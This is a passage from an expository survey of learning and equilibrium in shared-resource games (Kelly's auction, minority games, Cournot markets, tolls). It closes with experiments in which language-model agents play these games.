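Maximising total benefit can leave some users with nothing, as the price takers' outcome did in the worst case of Kelly's auction. Kelly proposed a standard that avoids this. An allocation is **proportionally fair** if switching to any other feasible allocation would change the users' shares by percentages that add up to zero or less.

Suppose two links, each with a capacity of 1, lie in a row. One long-distance user needs both links, and two other users each need a different one. Total use is highest, at 2, if the long-distance user gets nothing. Equal shares would give everyone ½, for a total of 1.5. The proportionally fair allocation gives the long-distance user ⅓ and the others ⅔ each, for a total of about 1.67. Moving from there to equal shares would raise the long-distance user's share by 50% and cut the other two by 25% each, so the percentage changes add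 up to zero.

Price takers in Kelly's auction reach this allocation if each user's benefit is the logarithm of its capacity, so that every 1% increase in capacity is worth the same to that user. The efficient allocation is then also the proportionally fair one, because the total benefit is the sum of the logarithms.

Impact-aware users generally do not reach it. Suppose two users share a single link, and one values each percentage increase in its share twice as much as the other does. Price takers divide the link 67 to 33, in proportion to these values. In the Nash equilibrium the division is 59 to 41, because the larger user has more to lose from a higher price and holds back more. Counting one's impact therefore makes the outcome fairer if fairness means equal shares, but less fair if it means shares that reflect how much the users value capacity.

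### Envy and inequality on shared computers

In Kelly's auction, users can keep the money they do not bid. Feldman, Lai and Zhang (2009), in *The Proportional-Share Allocation Market for Computational Resources*, study a version in which each user has a fixed budget that is worth nothing outside the market. Users divide their budgets among several machines, and each machine divides its capacity in proportion to the bids. Tycoon, which HP Labs and CERN were using in 2008, worked this way.

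The comparison uses three quantities. **Efficiency** is total benefit as a share of the maximum. **Utility uniformity** is the lowest benefit any user receives divided by the highest. **Envy-freeness** compares how much a user values its own allocation with how much it would value someone else's. A score of 1 or more means nobody would want to swap.

Price takers with equal budgets never envy each other, because at the going prices each could have bought what any other user bought. Impact-aware users can envy each other, but Feldman and colleagues prove that the envy-freeness score is at least 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83, in any Nash equilibrium with equal budgets. This means each user values its own allocation at least about 83% as much as any other user's.

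An example with two users and two machines illustrates the effect of anticipating prices. Suppose Ann values the first machine at 0.7 and the second at 0.3, Ben has the opposite preferences, and each has a budget of 1. If both are price takers, each spends the whole budget on their favourite machine and gets all of it, for a benefit of 0.7 each, which is the best possible outcome.

If both are price takers, however, Ben bids nothing on the first machine, so Ann could secure it with a tiny bid. An impact-aware Ann would move money to the second machine, where even a small bid wins some capacity. In the Nash equilibrium, each user bids 0.7 on the favourite machine and 0.3 on the other. Each benefits by 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and efficiency is 83%. There is still no envy or inequality, but both users are worse off than under price taking.

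Stronger preferences can also produce inequality. Once each user puts more than about 85% of the total value on its favourite machine, unequal equilibria exist alongside the symmetric one. In these, one user gets most of its favourite machine with a small bid, because the other user hardly wants it. It spends the rest of its budget on the other machine. In the extreme case, this user gets all of its favourite machine and half of the other user's. The other user gets half as much benefit as the first, and efficiency is 75%.

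Feldman and colleagues show that worst-case efficiency can fall in proportion to 1/√m as the number of users, m, grows. In their example, 10 specialists each want a different one of 10 machines, and 100 other users value all the machines equally. The best allocation gives each specialist a whole machine, for a total benefit of 10. In the Nash equilibrium, the bids on each machine total 11, each specialist gets an eleventh of the machine they want, and the total benefit is only about 1.8.

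This loss arises because equal budgets give the 100 users who care little about any particular machine ten times the combined spending power of the 10 who care a lot. Anticipating prices does not cause it. The same bids are also a competitive equilibrium, since all machines cost the same and each specialist already spends its whole budget on the right one.

Typical cases are milder. Feldman and colleagues simulated 100 machines and up to 250 users with random preferences. Users started by bidding in proportion to their preferences, then repeatedly adjusted their bids in response to the others'. The bids usually settled within about five rounds.

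| Measure | Nash equilibrium in the simulations | Guaranteed minimum for m users |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | about 0.90 | of order 1/√m |
| Utility uniformity | above 0.6 | 1/m |
| Envy-freeness | at least 0.97 | 0.83 |

Efficiency stayed near 0.90 regardless of the number of users. The allocation with the highest total benefit often left some users with nothing, so its uniformity and envy-freeness could fall to zero. When users kept bidding in proportion to their preferences, the outcome was slightly fairer than the Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium was 30–50% more efficient. Feldman and colleagues did not simulate price takers, so their results cannot be used to separate how much of the 10% loss in efficiency comes from anticipating prices and how much from fixed budgets.

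### A toll reverses the ranking

We can use the bridge and the bypass to test directly why impact-aware agents do better in some systems and worse in others. Suppose the city charges a toll on the bridge worth half an hour of travel time. Price takers now cross until the bridge takes half an hour, which puts half the traffic on it, the optimal share.

An impact-aware company stops where X + x + ½ = 1, so the share of traffic on the bridge is k/(2(k + 1)), which is too low. Total travel time in the next table excludes the toll, because the city receives what the travellers pay.

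| Who controls the traffic | Total travel time, no toll | Total travel time, toll of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 company | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| 2 companies | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| 10 companies | 0.917 | 0.752 |
| Price takers | 1 | 0.750 |

Price takers do worst without the toll and best with it. The single company, which needed no toll, does worst when there is one. With two companies, the toll does not improve the outcome, because it cuts the share of traffic using the bridge from two thirds to one third, and both are equally far from the ideal half.

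The toll that works for price takers charges for the whole delay a traveller causes. A company already counts the part that falls on its own traffic, so this toll makes it count that part twice. Cominetti and colleagues show that the right toll for a company covers only the delay it causes others. For k equal companies at the bridge, this toll is ½(1 − 1/k), which is ¼ for two companies and zero for one. A city that does not know whether travellers count their own impact therefore cannot tell which toll to set.

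Kelly's auction resembles the bridge with the full toll, because the price already makes each user pay for the capacity it takes from others. If a large user holds back further, it leaves capacity to people who value it less. The minority game and the bridge without a toll have no such charge, and in both, an agent that limits the damage it does to itself also spares the others. On the three freight roads, A limits the damage to itself by shifting it onto B. Counting one's own impact helps the group when it reduces harm that nobody has paid for, but hurts the group when the price already covers that harm or when the agent shifts it onto others.

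## Which learning rules reach which equilibrium

Learners judge a choice by comparing its payoff with another payoff, such as the one a different choice would have earned, their own previous payoff, or a rival's. Which equilibrium they approach depends largely on whether this comparison includes their own effect on the total, leaves it out, or mixes it with everyone else's.

### What an agent has to know

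In the minority game, an agent can correct fully for its own impact if it knows the total, A, and its own action. It doesn't need to know what any other agent did or how many agents there are. A price taker uses only A, but it already knows its own action, so correcting for its impact would take one more subtraction and no more observations.

Some learners account for their impact without knowing A. If an agent tries its options in turn and records only what each one earned, those payoffs already include the effect of its own actions. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, cite a proof by Alan Beggs that this kind of trial and error reaches the Nash equilibrium in Cournot games like the one they study. It can be slow, because the agent learns about an option only while using it.

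The shortcut described earlier, a small bonus for the strategy just played, requires the agent to remember only which strategy that was. But the bonus has to equal twice the share of situations in which the used and unused strategies prescribe opposite actions. In those situations a price taker credits the unused strategy with 2 too much, while in all others it credits that strategy correctly.

| Situations in which the strategies disagree | Bonus that corrects fully |
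|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.4 |

Marsili and colleagues draw strategies at random, so any two strategies disagree in about half of all situations, and a bonus of 1 is right on average. With P situations, the typical error is 1/√P, which is 0.5 for four situations and 0.01 for 10,000. An agent whose two strategies are nearly alike would overcorrect with a bonus of 1 and could get stuck using the worse strategy.

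The shortcut also requires every action to have the same impact. In the market with private signals, a trader's impact grows with its investment, so the trader has to know how much each euro moves the price.

### When agents see only which side won

In the original minority game, each member of the smaller side gains one point and each member of the larger side loses one, whatever the margin. Marsili and colleagues describe the collective behaviour as qualitatively the same as with payoffs of −aA. With the one-point payoffs, however, an agent's own choice affects the result only when the others split evenly, and then whichever side it joins loses.

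If 100 other agents choose sides by tossing coins, they split evenly in about 8% of rounds. In those rounds, a price taker loses and records that the other side would have won, but that side would have lost if the agent had joined it. An agent that sees only the winning side cannot correct this error because it cannot distinguish these losses from others.

The agent can still add a bonus, but the right size depends on how often the others split evenly, which in turn depends on how many there are and how well they coordinate. With 100 coin-tossers and random strategies, the right bonus is about 0.08. A bonus of 1 would be about 12 times too large and would make the agent keep almost any strategy it started with.

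The right bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the population size N grows. But if the number of situations grows in proportion to N, the average differences between strategies shrink at the same rate, so the agent's impact still matters to its choice.

### Best replies and ties

Players can also account for their own impact by using the others' recent play to form a belief about what they will do next, then choosing a best reply to it. Kets and Voorneveld compare two versions of this process in the minority game. In Hurkens's version, players may choose any best reply to any belief that recent play supports, and the theory makes no sharp prediction. In Kets and Voorneveld's own version, a player with several equally good replies repeats the one it used most recently. Play then converges to an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, provided that players remember at least two rounds.

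Tie-breaking matters because, in a split of 51 to 50, each of the 51 agents on the larger side loses whether it stays or moves alone. If several of them move at once, they destroy the nearly even split, but it persists if agents stay put when tied.

### Agents that forget

So far, all past payoffs have counted equally in an agent's scores. *Learning to coordinate in a complex and non-stationary world* (Marsili, Mulet and colleagues, 2001) studies fully impact-aware agents that forget. After every round, each score loses a fraction λ/P of its value before the agent adds the newest payoff. A payoff's weight therefore falls to about a third after P/λ rounds, and if λ = 0 the agent never forgets.

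With two strategies per agent and ten agents per situation, agents can stay well coordinated only if the forgetting rate, λ, is below about 0.46 times the learning rate, Γ. Above that, they forget too quickly to learn how their strategies fit together, and they play almost at random. Agents that learn more slowly therefore need longer memories to coordinate. With 30 situations and Γ = 0.1, they need to remember about 650 rounds.

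A rough calculation gives nearly the same threshold. When agents outnumber situations, they can change their preferences in many ways that leave the average totals unchanged, so only the impact correction and forgetting act on these changes. The correction makes a small preference grow at a rate of Γ/(2P) per round, and forgetting shrinks it at a rate of λ/P, so the preference grows only if λ is below Γ/2. Agents' existing preferences weaken the correction slightly, which lowers the threshold.

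Staying below the threshold does not guarantee coordination. Marsili, Mulet and colleagues first let agents who never forget settle into a Nash equilibrium and then gradually shortened their memory. In this experiment coordination lasted up to the threshold. But when agents started from scratch, with all scores at zero, the result depended on both memory and learning rate:

- With slow learning and long memory, they always reached the coordinated state.
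- In an intermediate range, they sometimes reached it and sometimes got stuck in a state with large swings.
- With fast learning and short memory, they never reached it.

The swings can sustain themselves because they add noise to the scores. The noise is proportional to the group's waste, so a badly coordinated group produces noise that keeps it from improving. In these simulations, every agent calculates its own impact correctly and a good equilibrium exists, but the group does not find it.

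Marsili, Mulet and colleagues also simulated a changing world, with about 316 agents and 32 situations. Every 1,000 rounds, a new situation replaced an old one, and all strategies received new random actions for it. Each agent always played its highest-scoring strategy.

With λ = 2.5, where payoffs faded in about 13 rounds, the agents kept adapting, apart from occasional lapses. With λ = 3.5, where payoffs faded in about nine rounds, they coordinated well at first, but then jumped to a state with large swings and recovered only occasionally. Waste per agent was usually either about 0.01 or about 1.

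Agents who never forgot did worse than those with a suitable finite memory, because their scores still included payoffs from situations that no longer existed. With the best memory length, waste was almost as low as in an unchanging world.

### Copying the most successful firm

Agents can behave like price takers even if they don't take prices as given. In 1997, Fernando Vega-Redondo studied firms in a Cournot market that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous round and occasionally make a mistake. As mistakes become rare, the firms spend almost all their time at the competitive outcome, even if there are only two.

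In the shared server example from the first section, each unit of work is worth 12 minus the total load. Suppose the two firms start at the Nash equilibrium, with 4 units each, and one of them deviates from it.

| Work of the two firms | Value per unit | Gain of the first firm | Gain of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
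| 6 and 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 6 | −1 | −7 | −6 |

When the first firm moves from 4 to 5, it loses 1 but its rival loses 4. The first firm is now more successful, so the rival copies it. The same thing happens at 5, and the process ends at 6, where a firm that moves in either direction does worse than its rival. A firm's effect on the value of a unit is the same for all firms, so it drops out of any comparison between them. The larger firm therefore earns more whenever a unit has positive value.

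*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends Vega-Redondo's result to a wider class of games, including contests for a prize and the use of common resources such as fishing grounds. Radi notes that the original proof requires only that firms sell the same good and choose from a finite set of outputs, that demand slopes downwards, and that a competitive equilibrium exists.

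In theory, the result is fragile. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) show that with even the slightest difference in costs, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount occurs some of the time in the long run. Suppose that the two firms on the server each do 6 units, but one has a cost advantage of 0.1 per unit. If that firm cuts back to 5.5, it earns 3.3 and its rival earns 3.0, so the rival copies the cut. In their experiment with people, however, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

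Memory also weakens the prediction, because a firm that looks back at earlier rounds may notice that a smaller output once earned more than any firm earns now. If imitators remember at least the previous round, long-run output can lie anywhere between the Nash and competitive levels.

Nicolaas Vriend compared the two kinds of learning in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference Between Individual and Social Learning* (2000). He simulated a Cournot market under each, using an evolutionary algorithm in which successful output rules spread and recombine. Output moved towards the competitive level when firms learned from each other's rules, and towards the Nash level when each firm learned only from what its own set of rules had earned. The algorithm and the market were the same in both cases, so the difference came from whose payoffs a firm compared.

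Imitators may also do better than firms that account for their own impact. Schipper (2005) models a market in which some firms copy the most successful firm and others choose the best reply to the others' last output, and finds that the imitators end up better off. If an imitator on the server does 6 units, its rival's best reply is 3. The imitator then gains 18 and the rival 9, so the imitator has no more successful firm to copy and keeps doing 6. Schipper suggests that imitators would drive the optimisers out of the market, contrary to Milton Friedman's conjecture that competition favours firms that maximise profit.

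### People in Cournot markets

Earlier laboratory studies found that people who see each other's outputs and profits, but do not know how profits arise, produce close to the competitive amount. These studies typically lasted about 50 periods. Friedman and colleagues extended the game to 1,200 periods of four seconds each, with 72 students in groups of two or three. The students changed partners every 400 periods.

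The price was 120 divided by total output, and each unit cost 10 to make. Nobody could produce more than the competitive amount.

| | Output per person, groups of two | Output per person, groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 6 | 4 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Highest joint profit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Median, periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Median, periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 |
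| Median, periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Median, periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

Within 25 periods, median output was closer to the competitive level than to the Nash level, as Vega-Redondo's theory predicts. It then fell below the Nash level without settling there. Pairs came close to the highest joint profit, while groups of three produced much less than the Nash output but mostly stayed far from full collusion.

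Friedman and colleagues estimated how much each person's next move depended on different rules of thumb. In the first 50 periods, people moved about 60% of the way towards the highest output in the group. In the last 50, they moved 10% of the way or less. Instead, they moved towards the average output of the others, by about a third of the distance in pairs and more than half in groups of three.

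People also tended to keep changing output in the same direction if their profit had just risen and to reverse if it had fallen. Earlier theoretical work summarised by Friedman and colleagues shows that firms following only this rule reach the highest joint profit if they all move at once, and the Nash equilibrium if they take turns. A firm that moves alone sees only its own effect on the price. When all firms cut output together, each responds as if its own cut had caused the whole price rise.

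The students came to collude without first learning to make the best reply, and their choices showed no tendency towards it, early or late. In a paid quiz afterwards, very few recognised that the best reply to the Nash output was the same output, and most thought that producing more would be more profitable. Neither equilibrium described the outcome in such small groups. The results do not show what happens in large groups, where matching and punishing each other is much harder.

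### Beliefs that confirm themselves

A firm that tries to account for its impact may misjudge the size of that impact and never find out. Suppose each firm on the server believes one more unit of its own work lowers the value of every unit by β, when the true figure is 1. Each firm stops adding work when the value of a unit equals β times its own work, which gives the following outcomes.

| Believed impact, β | Work per firm | Value per unit | Gain per firm |
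|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

Each row is a **conjectural equilibrium**, in which every agent chooses the best action given its beliefs and observes what it expected. Price takers and firms with the correct belief are two special cases. With β = 2, each firm acts as if the other would match any change in its work, and they reach the best outcome for the pair. In all four cases, a firm that keeps its work constant sees the same value per unit every round, so it can't learn what would happen if it changed its work.

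When only one agent misjudges its impact, overestimating it can be worse than ignoring it. For example, a seller whose costs are half the square of its output, q, and who faces a price of 12 − 0.1q does best by selling 10, which earns 60. If it ignored its impact and took the price as given, it would sell 10.9 and earn 59.5. If it believed that each unit lowers the price by 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would sell only 7.5 and earn 56.25. This seller does worse by overestimating its impact by a factor of more than 2.2 than by ignoring it.

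Michael Wellman and Junling Hu found the same danger in simulations, in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning* (1998). In their market, one agent tried to learn its influence on prices while the others were price takers. The market reliably settled into a conjectural equilibrium, but which one depended heavily on the learner's initial belief, which could leave the learner better or worse off than if it had taken prices as given.

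Market rules can make such beliefs less important. In *Decentralized Pricing and the Equivalence between Nash and Walrasian Equilibrium* (2016), Antoine Mandel and Herbert Gintis analyse exchange economies in which each trader sets its own private prices. They give conditions on the trading rules under which the only strict Nash equilibria are competitive ones. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who deviates is worse off. Under these rules, a trader who asks for too much can lose its trading partners instead of moving a common price. The result holds even in small economies and implies that competitive equilibria are locally stable under many evolutionary learning rules.

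### Estimating impact from prices

In many real markets, agents see prices but not the total of everyone's orders. *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition* (Hossain, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who repeatedly buy something, such as shares or computing time, over several time steps. Every order has a permanent and a temporary effect on the price. After each round, an agent sees how the price moved and receives estimates of both effects.

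It can then work backwards from the price change to total demand. If each unit of demand raises the price by 2 cents in the first time step and the price rose by 60 cents, total demand was 30 units. An agent that bought 10 of them knows that the others bought 20. From this figure and its estimated price impact, it works out how a different schedule of purchases would have changed its costs, and it shifts its plan in the direction that would have lowered them. If it wrongly believes that each unit moves the price by 3 cents, it misjudges both its own impact and the others' demand.

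Hossain and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, allowing for the agents' private information. If all agents learn in this way, their final strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. The bound on the approximation error, ε, has one part that shrinks with more rounds and another proportional to the errors in the impact estimates. The bound on the second part grows slowly with more rounds, so agents are guaranteed to approach the exact equilibrium only if their estimates also improve.

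In a simulation with market data for the Canadian and US dollars, two agents played 500 rounds and approached the exact equilibrium. The bound depends on the number of agents, so the theorem does not show that a large population would learn equally well.

### Language models as players

Yao and colleagues tested how agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play Kelly's auction and a Cournot game. Most of their experiments had two agents and ten rounds. The agents ran in separate sessions and could not communicate.

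Agents instructed to maximise their gain in the current round alone converged to the Nash equilibrium. Agents instructed to maximise their total gain over many rounds changed their choices very slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. Without information about the number of rounds, play became unstable.

Yao and colleagues then told the agents that they could all gain by bidding less in the auction or producing less in the Cournot game. In the auction, they also suggested low bids as a signal and high bids as a punishment. Each agent in the auction valued the whole link at 2, and each unit in the Cournot game was worth 15 minus total output. The next table shows the predictions for the two games.

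| Choice per agent | Price takers | Nash equilibrium | Best for the agents together | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid in Kelly's auction | 1 | 0.5 | As low as possible | Cut bids from 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.2, then approached the joint best |
| Output in the Cournot game | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 | Started at 5 and reached 3.75 by round five |

Play thus settled at the Nash prediction or even further from the price-taking outcome. When the experimenters made one Cournot agent raise its output, the other retaliated by producing 5, then returned to 3.75 once the first had cut back. Cooperation weakened near the end, and in the last round an agent chose its best reply.

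The low bids did not make the auction more efficient. Two users who value capacity equally each get half the link whether they both bid 0.5 or 0.1, so lower bids only reduce the link operator's revenue.

With more than two agents, the models still cooperated when they could see each other agent's choices. When they could see only the total, they acted somewhat erratically, even though an agent's payoff depends only on its own choice and that total. Yao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fairness influences the models' choices. The result also fits Green's argument that punishment fails when nobody can observe individual firms' actions.

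The instructions in these experiments gave each agent a payoff formula that already included the effect of its own choice on the price. The agents had to use that information, but the experiments do not test whether a language model would learn about this effect from experience.
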